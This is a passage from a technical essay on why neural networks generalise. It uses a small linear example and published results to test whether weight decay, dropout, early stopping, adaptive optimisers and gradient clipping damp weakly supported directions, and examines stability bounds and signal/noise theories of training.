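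The covariance of L has the eigenvalue 1.25 along the direction $(1,1,1,1,0,4)$. It has the eigenvalue 0.25 along three directions that raise some individual weights and lower others, and zero along the remaining two. Because all the labels are equal, training never enters the 0.25 directions. Gradient descent moves straight along $(1,1,1,1,0,4)$ until $a+s=1$, and ends at

$$a = 0.2, \qquad s = 0.8.$$

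Both filters multiply this solution by a single number. Weight decay multiplies it by $1.25/(1.25+\lambda)$, which gives

$$a = \frac{1}{5+4\lambda}, \qquad s = \frac{4}{5+4\lambda},$$

and early stopping gives $a_t = 0.2\,[1-(1-1.25\eta)^t]$ and $s_t = 4a_t$. The ratio is one to four for every penalty and every stopping time. Neither method damps the individual features selectively, because the individual and shared weights move together along one eigen-direction and a filter cannot separate them. The held-out prediction only gets worse: at $\lambda = 0.25$ it is 0.67 instead of 0.8, when the right answer is 1.

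Weight decay does affect some datasets more than others. On M, where the examples have nothing in common, all four directions that training uses have the eigenvalue 0.25. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.25$ lets the model fit half of M but 83% of L. Weight decay therefore hinders memorising random data more than learning real data, which matches what Arpit and colleagues saw for explicit regularisation in networks. But this difference between datasets doesn't help someone who trains only on L.

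An L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, behaves quite differently. Its pull on a weight has the constant size $\lambda$, however small the weight. If $r = 1-a-s$ is the remaining error on each example, the examples push the shared weight with strength $r$ and each individual weight with strength $r/4$. The shared weight comes to rest where $r = \lambda$. At that point the push on an individual weight is only $\lambda/4$, too weak to hold it away from zero. For $\lambda$ below 1 the solution is therefore

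$$a = 0, \qquad s = 1-\lambda.$$

This is how the "background force" of Chatterjee and Zielinski would behave, although the force does not always take effect from the start. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the initial push of 0.25 on each individual weight exceeds the pull, so these weights first grow and then shrink back to zero once $r$ falls below 0.4.

The median gradient moves only the shared weight. With no opposing pull, that weight reaches 1, so the held-out prediction is exactly right.

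### Input dropout

Dropout is usually random in the hidden layers of a network, but a linear model has only its inputs to drop. With drop probability $p$ and the usual rescaling of the survivors, the average prediction for one example is still $w\cdot x$, and its variance over the random draws is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance. Averaged over the training examples, dropout therefore adds to the ordinary loss the penalty

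$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j M_j\,w_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad M_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

It resembles weight decay, except that the second moment $M_j$ of each feature, its mean square over the training set, scales the penalty on that feature's weight. On L, the second moment is 1 for the shared feature and 1/4 for each individual feature. With four individual features, the loss to minimise is

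$$\tfrac12(1-a-s)^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\left(a^2+s^2\right),$$

which treats $a$ and $s$ alike. The solution is

$$a = s = \frac{1}{2+\kappa}.$$

Dropout removes the four-to-one preference for the shared feature. With $p = 0.5$ both weights are 1/3, and as $p$ approaches zero both approach 1/2. When the dropout rate is very low, gradient descent first comes close to weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which fit the data almost perfectly, and then drifts slowly towards equal weights because only the small penalty distinguishes one good fit from another.

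Unlike weight decay, dropout does not shrink a weight more when its feature is rare. Suppose a feature equals 1 in a fraction $q$ of the examples and 0 in the rest, with the same error $r$ on each example. The average push on its weight is $qr$. Weight decay pulls back with $\lambda w$, so the weight settles at $qr/\lambda$, in proportion to the number of examples that contain the feature. Dropout pulls back with $\kappa q w$, so $q$ cancels and the weight settles at $r/\kappa$, however few examples contain the feature. The L1 penalty pulls back with $\lambda$, so the weight stays at zero unless $qr$ exceeds $\lambda$.

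The table compares the methods on L at equal training loss, with each setting chosen so that the model predicts 2/3 for every training example. The held-out prediction equals the shared weight.

| Method | Setting | Individual weight | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | $\lambda = 0.625$ | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| Early stopping | between steps 8 and 9 at $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| Input dropout | $p = 0.5$ | 0.333 | 0.333 |
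| L1 penalty | $\lambda = 1/3$ | 0 | 0.667 |
| Median gradient | stopped at the same fit | 0 | 0.667 |

Statisticians knew that dropout is lenient towards rare features well before anyone proposed the damping claim, and they saw it as a strength. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for a wider class of models. For logistic regression, which predicts a probability $\pi_i$ for each example, it is approximately

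$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i\sum_j \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2.$$

An example in which feature $j$ is zero adds nothing to the penalty on $w_j$. A rare feature can therefore have a large weight while incurring little penalty if the model's predictions are confident whenever the feature is present, since $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ is then small.

Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They gave all the features the same expected second moment, so that the result would not merely reflect a rescaling. With 75 training examples, each useful feature was active in about three. On test examples with active useful features, dropout reached an accuracy of 0.73 and an L2 penalty reached 0.66, each at its best setting. Dropout also beat the L2 penalty on all six of their text-classification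 datasets, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Rare words are often highly informative about a document, so damping everything with little support would have been a mistake there.

Later analyses agree about the direction of the effect. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) bounded the exact penalty rather than the approximation, and its bounds also suggest that the penalty is lighter on the weights of rare features. *Altitude Training* (2014) likewise notes that dropout favours rare features compared with an L2 penalty. In these models, dropout is evidence against the damping claim if "weakly supported" means that few examples contain the feature.

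Deep networks are harder to judge because dropout acts on activations that themselves change during training. Wei and colleagues derived an approximate penalty for this case. For one layer with activations $h_k$, and up to a constant, it is the average over training examples of

$$\sum_k h_k(x)^2\,\big[J^\top H J\big]_{kk},$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's activations and $H$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a linear model with squared loss, $J$ is just the weights and $H$ is 1, which gives back the penalty above. A unit that is silent on most examples adds nothing to the penalty on those examples, so the leniency towards rare features plausibly carries over to rarely active units. Wei and colleagues did not test for that.

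Wei and colleagues showed that the derived penalty captures much of what dropout does. They tested it on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, using perplexity, a measure of next-word prediction error. A tuned L2 penalty reached a validation perplexity of 112.04, the derived penalty 84.52 and real dropout 73.76. The derived penalty reached 72.99 when they added noise designed to imitate dropout's random updates. They also say that dropout regularises "stability", meaning that the loss on a training example changes little when its hidden activations change. This is different from algorithmic stability.

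A network can also respond to dropout in ways that a linear model cannot. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout tends to line up the input weights of hidden units along a few directions, which makes the network simpler. This could in principle favour features that many examples share, and the linear calculation does not rule it out.

### One wrong label

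The data so far have been kind to gradient descent, because training never had to enter the 0.25 directions. Now change the label of example 4 from 1 to −1 and leave its input alone. The covariance stays the same, since it does not depend on the labels, but the labels now have two parts:

$$(1,1,1,-1) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5) + (0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,-1.5).$$

Training fits the common part along the direction with eigenvalue 1.25, as before. It fits the rest, which distinguishes example 4 from the others, using only the individual weights, along a direction with eigenvalue 0.25. Full training ends at the weights $(0.6, 0.6, 0.6, -1.4, 0, 0.4)$. These reproduce all four labels and give a prediction of 0.4 for a fresh example.

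Weight decay and early stopping now damp the memorising part more than the shared part. At $\lambda = 0.25$, weight decay keeps 83% of the shared part and 50% of the memorising part. Early stopping at the matching time, $\eta t = 4$ with small steps, keeps 99% and 63%. This is the damping that Chatterjee and Zielinski describe, and it appeared only once the examples conflicted.

It does not help with the fresh example, however. The memorising part of the solution has no weight on the shared feature or on the fresh example's own feature, so the prediction depends only on the shared part. Weight decay lowers this prediction from 0.4 to 0.33, further from the right answer of 1, and the loss on the fresh example rises from 0.18 to 0.22. The generalisation gap in loss shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.13 even though the model is worse, because the training loss rises more, from 0 to 0.10.

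Damping does help on a test input that contains example 4's own feature. If example 4's input reappears with its correct label, the fully trained model predicts −1, while the model with weight decay predicts −0.33. The benefit depends on whether test inputs contain the features the model used to memorise. The six-feature example is constructed so that they never do. Real images and texts share more features, so memorised errors have more chances to do harm.

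| Method | Prediction for a fresh example | Prediction for the mislabelled input |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Early stopping, $\eta t = 4$ | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Input dropout, $p = 0.5$ | 0.17 | −0.42 |
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Median gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The right answer is 1 in both columns. The L1 model memorises a good deal, with a weight of −1.33 on example 4's own feature. It still does well on the fresh example because fitting the wrong label through that feature reduces the label's influence on the shared weight. Performance on the fresh example depends less here on how much the model memorises than on whether memorising disturbs the shared weight.

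The median gets everything right, but damping explains only a small part of its advantage. If we damp the individual features completely by fixing their weights at zero, and keep the ordinary average gradient, the shared weight ends at 0.5, the mean of the four labels. This improves the fresh prediction from 0.4 to 0.5. The rest of the improvement, from 0.5 to 1, occurs because the median follows the other three examples and ignores example 4's push on the shared feature, which is the most strongly supported direction in the dataset. When robust averaging improves a network trained on noisy labels, it may likewise do so by ignoring wrong examples that are outnumbered in strongly supported directions.

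### Adaptive optimisers remove the preference

The four-to-one ratio on L depends on steps being proportional to the average gradient, and Adam's steps are not. When every batch contains the full training set, the gradient on an individual weight is always a quarter of the gradient on the shared weight. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its past size, which is also a quarter as large for the individual weight, so the two weights move at the same speed. Both reach 0.5, and the held-out prediction is 0.5 instead of 0.8.

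This is a case of a general result. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved that Adam and the related optimisers AdaGrad and RMSProp, starting from zero, converge to a solution proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ on least-squares problems that have an exact solution of that form. This solution keeps the sign of each feature's total push and discards its size. Dropout at a very low rate ends at the same weights on L, which is consistent with an observation by Wager and colleagues that dropout and AdaGrad both adjust for how often a feature occurs.

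Wilson and colleagues used the result to construct a dataset on which methods without this preference fail on new data. One feature equals the label, two are always 1, and every example also has features that no other example shares. Gradient descent classifies all new data correctly unless negative examples outnumber positive ones by three to one or more. The adaptive methods give the useful feature no more weight than the two constant ones and label every new example positive. Treating features equally can also help. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam learn a richer set of features than those trained with gradient descent and are more robust to misleading features. Gradient descent's simpler solutions can still generalise better when the test data resemble the training data.

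Weight decay can repair the problem in a linear model. A convex loss with any L2 penalty, however small, has a single best solution, which both Adam and gradient descent must reach if training succeeds (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*). On L, this solution sets each individual weight to $1/(5+4\lambda)$ and the shared weight to $4/(5+4\lambda)$. This restores the four-to-one ratio, so the penalty favours the shared feature compared with Adam alone. AdamW does not have this effect with full batches, because it applies the decay outside the division. The individual and shared weights therefore take equal steps and decay equally, and their ratio stays at one to one.

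The repair also fails in a two-layer network that Zou and colleagues analysed. They used artificial images that contain one patch with a feature common to all examples and one patch of noise. Both gradient descent and full-batch Adam reached zero training error. Gradient descent learned the feature and had almost no test error, but Adam fitted the noise and did no better than guessing on test data, even with an L2 penalty. The penalty is too weak to matter early in training, and later it only moves the network to a nearby minimum that preserves what the network has already learned. Zou and colleagues call their data an extreme case, because the noise patch also contains a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign.

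The ratio returns to four to one if training on L uses one example at a time and moves each weight by a fixed amount $\eta$ according to the sign of its gradient, a common simplification of Adam. The shared weight then moves at every step, while each individual weight moves at one step in four. (Adam's long averages would make the ratio about two to one.) If the loss also includes an L2 penalty, the only gradient on an individual weight when its feature is absent from the current example is $\lambda a$, and the sign rule turns even a tiny $\lambda a$ into a full step towards zero. Each individual weight thus gets one step up for every three steps down and stays near zero, while the shared weight rises to about $1/(1+\lambda)$. The L2 penalty therefore acts as a "background force" with sign-based steps and small batches, although it does not under plain gradient descent.

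*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the network and data of Zou and colleagues. With small batches, Adam with an L2 penalty learns the shared feature and reaches almost zero test error, because weight decay keeps erasing what the network has recently memorised about single examples. With large batches, the same method fits the noise. Batch size makes the same difference with AdamW, but there weight decay takes effect mainly late in training, after the small batches have slowed the memorisation.

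On CIFAR-10, the test error of two standard image classifiers rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold, with both Adam and AdamW. At a batch size of 16, the error jumped with Adam for penalties above 0.05, but with AdamW it had not jumped at 0.5. These experiments support the claim that batch size and penalty strength matter, but test error alone cannot show that damping of individual features caused the changes. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to their theory.

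## Stability theorems and what they predict about the gap

Unlike the weights in the linear examples, those of a deep network have no simple formula, but stability theorems don't need one. They bound how much the trained model can change if we replace one training example, and this also bounds the expected generalisation gap. The damping claim relies on this kind of argument, so we need to know what the theorems prove about weight decay, dropout and early stopping.

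### How a replaced example spreads through training

Hardt and colleagues compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent that use one example per step. Both runs start from the same weights and make the same random choices, but their training sets differ in one of the $m$ examples. The distance between the two sets of weights starts at zero, and each step can increase it in one of two ways:

- With probability $1-1/m$, both runs draw an example that they share. If their weights already differ, their gradients may differ too, and the distance grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta_t\beta$. Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $\beta$ limits how fast a per-example gradient changes as the weights move.
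- With probability $1/m$, the runs draw the example that differs. The two gradients may point in opposite directions, which adds at most $2\eta_t L$ to the distance. Here $L$ is a number, not the dataset of that name: the greatest length of any per-example gradient.

Since $L$ also limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, two models at distance $\delta$ differ in loss by at most $L\delta$ on any example. If the loss is convex and no learning rate exceeds $2/\beta$, steps on shared examples do not increase the distance at all. After $T$ steps, training is then $\epsilon$-uniformly stable with

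$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $L=1$, 50,000 examples and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 after ten passes through the data and 0.1 after five. Training for less time lowers the bound, which is the simplest formal argument for early stopping.

Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the distance between the two runs can grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by assuming that the learning rate falls at least as fast as $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The two runs stay identical until they first draw the replaced example, and the chance that this happens within $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/m$. By the time the runs separate, the steps are usually small. The bound grows like $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/m$. If $\beta c = 1$, for example, training for four times as long doubles the bound.

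### Weight decay and dropout in the bound

Weight decay multiplies the weights of both runs by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it also shrinks the difference between them. The growth factor falls from $1+\eta\beta$ to $1+\eta(\beta-\lambda)$. For a convex loss with an L2 penalty, the bound becomes $2L^2/(\lambda m)$ however long training lasts, where $L$ now refers to the penalised loss.

Weight decay therefore reduces the influence of a single example, in a precise sense. But the shrinkage used in the proof is equal in all directions and reduces what the two runs have in common as much as their differences, so the proof involves no selective damping. The effect on the bound may also be tiny in a deep network. At the edge of stability, the largest curvature is about $2/\eta$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, $\beta$ is at least about 20, and a weight decay of 0.1 lowers that only to 19.9.

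Hardt and colleagues model dropout as a random mask that sets part of each gradient to zero and reduces its average length by a factor $s$, so they replace $L$ with $sL$ in their bounds. A lower learning rate would shorten the steps in the same way, so this argument does not show selective damping either. It also omits the rescaling in current software. If a rescaled mask preserves the average of a gradient, it cannot reduce the gradient's expected length, and the bounds no longer improve.

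Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example. The generalisation gap often rose with the distance between the two networks' weights, and halving the learning rate roughly halved the gap on CIFAR-10. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with training time, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. These results support the stability account of step size and training time. But Hardt and colleagues report no comparison with and without weight decay or dropout, so the bound is the only evidence for those methods.

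The bound also ignores the data, which is a more basic limitation. Zhang and colleagues' small classifier had a gap in accuracy of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A bound that depends only on the training procedure must cover both cases, so it cannot explain why the gap is smaller with true labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that practical training lasts too long to be stable on every dataset, and that any explanation must take the dataset into account.

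### A bound that depends on gradient agreement

Their own theorem does this by adding coherence. It concerns the gap in loss, averaged over training sets of $m$ examples, and states that

$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta)\right]\sqrt{2\,\big(1-\alpha(w_{t-1})\big)}.$$

The weights just before step $t$ are $w_{t-1}$, and $\alpha(w_{t-1})$ is the coherence at those weights, taken over the whole distribution of examples and not only the training set. The product in square brackets is the expansion factor, which accounts for how much a difference that arose at step $t$ can grow during all later steps.

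The square root replaces the worst case assumed by Hardt and colleagues, in which two gradients point in opposite directions. For two examples drawn independently, the mean squared difference between their gradients is exactly $2(1-\alpha)$ times the mean squared gradient length. If all gradients agree, swapping one training example for another has no effect, and the bound is zero.

At this step, the published proof wrongly treats the replaced example as independent of the current weights, which depend on it once training has used it. One can repair the step by evaluating both gradients at the weights of a third run, which has a fresh example in that position. This multiplies $\beta$ by $1+2/m$, a negligible increase for a large dataset, and $\alpha$ then has to be averaged over runs.

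More seriously, coherence hardly affects the bound, which would halve only if $\alpha$ reached 0.75. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's main experiment on ImageNet, $m\alpha$ peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 examples, so $\alpha$ was about 0.0008. This lowers the square root by 0.04% compared with no coherence at all. On random images $m\alpha$ usually stayed below 5, which lowers the square root by at most 0.005%. The theorem therefore gives almost the same bound for a network that generalises and one that only memorises.

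Even on the six-feature data, where coherence is high, the bound captures little of the difference between the gaps for "real" and "random" data. Suppose that every new example has a feature that no other example shares. Coherence over the whole distribution is then close to 1/2 for the "real" data and 0 for the "random" data, so the square root in the bound is 1 for the "real" data and 1.41 for the "random" data. The actual gaps after full training are 0.02 and 0.5, a ratio of 25.

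The expansion factor makes the bound much looser. If the curvature is $2/\eta$, as at the edge of stability, then $1+\eta\beta$ is at least 3. The bound therefore multiplies a difference that arose 100 steps before the end of training by at least $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$. Chatterjee and Zielinski call their bound "extremely loose" and use it only qualitatively. They suspect that measuring coherence by layer, instead of averaging it over the whole network, would tighten it.

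### The predictions

Read qualitatively, the theorem makes several predictions about the gap.

| Change | Predicted effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Smaller | The bound is divided by $m$ |
| More training steps | Larger | Each step adds a term and expands the earlier ones |
| More label noise | Larger | Wrong labels reduce agreement between gradients |
| High coherence early instead of late | Smaller | Later steps expand early differences |
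| Full batches instead of small ones | Still small on real data | Batch size cancels out |

The predictions about dataset size and training time already follow from Hardt and colleagues' bound, and from most theories of overfitting. The prediction about label noise depends on the data and is more specific to coherence, although it is not very surprising in itself.

Some experimental evidence supports the importance of early steps. Hardt and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet and placed the differing example at either the beginning or the end of each pass through the data. The weights moved considerably further apart when it came at the beginning. This suggests that early differences grow, as the expansion factor implies, but the experiment did not vary coherence.

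Batch size cancels out because a batch of $b$ examples is $b$ times as likely to contain the replaced example as a batch of one, but that example contributes only $1/b$ of the gradient. Hardt and colleagues' argument for non-convex losses fails with full batches, because every step uses every example and the two runs separate at the first step. They wrote that they could not prove "any reasonable form of stability" in this case. Chatterjee and Zielinski's theorem covers full batches by using average stability instead of worst-case stability, but with a constant learning rate their bound still grows exponentially.

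Full-batch training of large networks takes a lot of compute, so there are few tests. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite some, including one by Chatterjee, in which networks trained this way generalised well. They also predict that full-batch training on ImageNet with a tiny learning rate would show "non-trivial generalization", but they did not run that experiment. That result would count against the idea that networks generalise only because they see each example rarely, or because random batches add useful noise. It would not show that gradient agreement is the right explanation, since several other explanations also don't depend on random batches.

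### The gap can fall during training

Chatterjee and Zielinski predict that, with a small enough learning rate, the generalisation gap cannot decrease as training progresses, because further steps can only reduce stability. This prediction is unusually easy to refute, and they say that a violation in practice would point to "an interesting limitation of the theory".

Their own "real" six-feature data violate it. The following calculation is new, but it needs only the weights from the linear model. Let $u$ be the fraction of each training label that the model has fitted. During training $u$ rises from 0 to 1, the prediction for every training example is $u$, and the prediction for the held-out example is $0.8u$. With labels of 1,

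$$\text{gap} = \tfrac12(1-0.8u)^2 - \tfrac12(1-u)^2 = \tfrac12\left(0.4u - 0.36u^2\right).$$

| Fraction fitted, $u$ | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.056 |
| 0.83 (weight decay, $\lambda=0.25$) | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| 1 (full training) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The gap peaks at 0.056 and then falls by almost two thirds, while the test loss improves throughout. A smaller learning rate would not help, because it only changes how fast the model moves along the same straight path. If every example has its own feature, all training sets of this size give the same numbers.

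Weight decay at $\lambda=0.25$ and early stopping at the same fit both leave a gap of 0.042, about twice that of full training. Either method brings the gap below that of full training only if the model fits less than one ninth of each label, which for weight decay requires $\lambda$ above 10. On the example that Chatterjee and Zielinski use to explain their theory, any moderate amount of weight decay or early stopping increases both the gap and the test loss.

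The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap, and a growing bound does not force the gap to grow, so the prediction that it grows never followed from the theorem. We can see where the reasoning fails by replacing one training example with another that has a new individual feature. The distance between the two trained models is $\sqrt2$ times the weight on an individual feature. It rises steadily from 0 to 0.28 during training, as the stability argument would suggest. But the loss becomes less sensitive to the weights as the errors shrink, and beyond $u=0.56$ this effect outweighs the growing distance. The bound does not capture this because it uses the same maximum slope $L$ throughout.

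Under weight decay, too, more stable weights do not imply a smaller gap. At $\lambda=0.25$ the distance between the two trained models is 0.24 instead of 0.28, so the weights depend less on any one example, yet the gap is larger. The prediction does hold on the "random" data, because the test loss stays constant while the training loss falls. Whether the gap grows during training thus depends on how much shared structure is left to learn.

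### Arbitrarily late generalisation

The gap can also fall very late. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, constructs models whose test loss becomes small arbitrarily long after their training loss does. The models are trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and their features stay fixed throughout training.

In the simplest version there are two training examples, and the output on each depends on a weight of its own. One weight learns quickly and the other slowly. The test outputs depend only on the slow weight, whose contribution to the training loss is small. Take learning rates along the two directions of 1 and 0.001, training targets of 1 and 0.1, and test outputs that are ten times the slow training output. Then

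$$\text{training loss} = \tfrac12\left(e^{-2t} + 0.01\,e^{-0.002t}\right), \qquad \text{test loss} = \tfrac12\,e^{-0.002t}.$$

The training loss falls to 0.01 at about $t=2.3$, but the test loss does not reach that level until about $t=1{,}956$. The gap between them rises to 0.49 and then shrinks towards zero without any regulariser. Stopping once the training loss looked small would therefore leave almost the largest gap of the whole run. Weight decay is no better, because with $\lambda=0.01$ the slow weight reaches only 9% of its target and the test loss never falls below 0.41.

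Amir also constructs a classifier whose test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% after a long delay. The slower the slow direction, the later and more sudden the jump, and the less the squared test loss changes during it. Predictions can move gradually for a long time and then cross the decision boundary almost together. A sudden fall in the accuracy gap can therefore happen without a sudden change in the weights or the loss gap.

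Amir's construction does not directly refute Chatterjee and Zielinski's prediction. Their theorem assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, but Amir chooses the test outputs by hand on inputs separate from the training inputs. Amir also presents the sudden jump as an existence result and does not claim that ordinary networks behave this way. The construction does show that directions learned slowly are not always harmful, since a slow direction can be the one that matters for the test data.

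### Signal, noise and the reservoir

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) addresses this distinction between directions that matter for test data and directions that do not. It follows the network's outputs along the path that training takes, without using global constants such as $L$ and $\beta$. Its basic object is a pattern of errors, a list with one entry per training example, such as "too high on example 1 and too low on example 2".

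Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the training outputs with respect to the weights. If $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $-J^\top e$. Litman and Guo add up the effect of these steps over the whole training run. The patterns along which training reduced the loss form the signal channel, and those with no reduction form the reservoir.

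The first result is that the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. For a pattern in the reservoir, the examples' contributions to $J^\top e$ cancel out at every moment, so the pattern does not move the weights and cannot change the output on any input. Suppose a training set contains the same image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled −1. The network can learn the average of the two labels, but their disagreement stays in the reservoir.

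This result is exact but limited. Many overparameterised networks can reduce every pattern of training error, which leaves the reservoir empty and puts any memorised noise in the signal channel. Amir's extension of the theory helps here by separating two reasons why a pattern may be nearly invisible in the test outputs: training may hardly reduce it, or what training learns from it may hardly transfer to test inputs.

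The six-feature data with one wrong label are an example of poor transfer, because the memorised part is in the signal channel but does not affect the fresh prediction.

For squared loss, Litman and Guo split the test error according to whether signal and noise fall in the signal channel or the reservoir. The network learns signal in the signal channel, and noise in the reservoir is harmless. Error comes from signal in the reservoir, which the network misses, and from noise in the signal channel, to the extent that it transfers to test inputs. A regulariser that damps a direction therefore reduces the error from noise but risks increasing the error from missed signal.

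The split remains valid while the network's features change. In one experiment, the matrix $JJ^\top$ changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and the movement of the training outputs still predicted that of the test outputs, with a correlation of 0.991. But the calculation uses quantities from the completed run, so it can identify which directions transferred only after training.

### Drift and diffusion

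Litman and Guo also explain why noise in the signal channel may have little effect. A batch gradient consists of an average part, which pulls steadily in one direction and causes drift, and a random part that depends on which examples are in the batch. The random parts partly cancel over many steps and cause only diffusion, as in a random walk. Over a training time $T$, a real pattern can move the test outputs by an amount proportional to $T$. For pure noise, the theorem limits the movement to the order of

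$$\frac{T}{\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}},$$

where $b$ is the batch size. With 50,000 examples, $1/\sqrt m$ is about 0.0045. Apart from constant factors, noise then drifts about 220 times more slowly than signal.

This is a clearer reason to stop early than the general stability bound gives. The network stops moving along a real pattern once it has learned it, but it can keep drifting slowly along noise for as long as errors remain. Stopping after the pattern is learned but before the drift has gone far keeps most of the signal and little of the noise, unless an important signal is also learned slowly, as in Amir's model.

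In Litman and Guo's formula, larger batches reduce the diffusion term and leave the drift term unchanged. This suggests that full-batch training should move the outputs less along noise, although the paper credits small-batch training with suppressing memorisation. The suppression comes from averaging over many training examples, which agrees with Chatterjee and Zielinski's prediction about full batches.

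The theorem also assumes that replacing two training examples changes the gradient along a noise direction only by an amount of order $1/m$. Without this assumption, the weights could already depend on the noise in the training set, and the drift need not be small. But the assumption is itself a form of stability, so the theorem cannot explain why training on real data is stable.

Litman and Guo's theory also differs from the damping claim in that it calls a direction noise if its average gradient over the whole population is zero, however many training examples support it. A rare but real feature counts as signal in their theory but as weakly supported in Chatterjee and Zielinski's. If only one training example contains the feature, its gradient can look exactly like that of a memorised error. An optimiser Litman and Guo derive from their theory also has to use agreement within the training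 data to assess directions.

### Closing the gap without improving the test loss

Fitting noise in the training labels creates a gap between training and test error, but it does no harm if the fitted noise does not affect test predictions. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. Amir cites the standard result for linear regression, that the smallest-norm exact fit can have nearly the best possible test error if the covariance of the inputs is suitable. Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to noise in directions that do not affect predictions on test inputs.

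A larger version of the six-feature data shows how this affects the damping claim. It has 1,000 training examples, each with the shared feature and its own individual feature, and 100 of them have flipped labels. Fresh examples have new individual features and the same 10% rate of wrong labels. The exact solutions are as follows.

| Method | Shared weight | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
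| Full training | 0.799 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Weight decay, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.791 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Individual weights fixed at zero | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Full training memorises all 100 wrong labels but barely changes the shared weight. The test loss of 0.18 is already the lowest possible, because no model can predict which fresh labels will be wrong. Weight decay acts as the damping claim describes, keeping 99% of the shared part and only 9% of the memorised part. This removes more than four fifths of the gap but doesn't improve predictions for fresh examples, so an experimenter who reported only the gap would wrongly count it as a success.

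With four examples and one wrong label, removing the individual weights improved the prediction on a fresh example from 0.4 to 0.5. The wrong label had a larger effect on the shared weight in that case than with 1,000 examples, where there is almost no error left to correct.

In the original "real" data, which have no wrong labels, the best L2 penalty is negative. A negative penalty rewards large weights, but the solution is still unique for $\lambda$ above −0.25 if we consider only weight vectors that are combinations of the training inputs. At $\lambda=-0.2$ the held-out prediction is 0.95, compared with 0.80 for no penalty and 0.67 for $\lambda=0.25$. Full training had left the shared weight too small, because the individual features accounted for part of each label, and the negative penalty compensates by enlarging every weight, including those on the individual features. The model then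 overshoots the training labels, predicting 1.19, so its training loss is 0.018 while its test loss is 0.001. The model with the best held-out predictions of the three therefore has a negative generalisation gap.

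## Experiments that suppress weakly supported directions directly

Experiments can test damping without relying on a loose bound by keeping the network, data and learning rate fixed and changing only how the per-example gradients combine into a step. If the network memorises examples through weakly supported directions, discarding those directions should reduce overfitting. Chatterjee took the idea from random forests, collections of decision trees that stop overfitting if every leaf must contain a minimum number of examples.

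### Clipping extreme gradients

Winsorised gradient descent clips outliers separately for each parameter. For parameter $j$, let $l_j$ be the $c$-th percentile of the per-example gradients $g_{i,j}$ and $u_j$ the $(100-c)$-th percentile. The step is

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \min\big(\max(g_{i,j},\, l_j),\, u_j\big).$$

With $c = 0$ this is ordinary gradient descent, and with $c = 50$ it uses the median, as in the six-feature example. To save computation, Chatterjee took the percentiles within each batch of 100, so $c$ is the number of examples clipped at each end. Suppose one example in the batch has a gradient of 1 on some parameter and the other 99 have 0. Setting $c = 1$ replaces the 1 with the next-largest value, 0, so the parameter does not move. If two examples have a gradient of 1, $c = 2$ is needed to remove their effect.

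Chatterjee tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 100 passes through the data, with $c$ set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 and label noise from 0 to 100%. Only the training labels were noisy, so training and test accuracy were not directly comparable. With 50% noise, a network that learned the digits perfectly would score 55% on the training labels and 100% on the test labels, a gap (training minus test) of −45 points. Chatterjee corrected for this by computing the test accuracy the network would have had on equally noisy labels.

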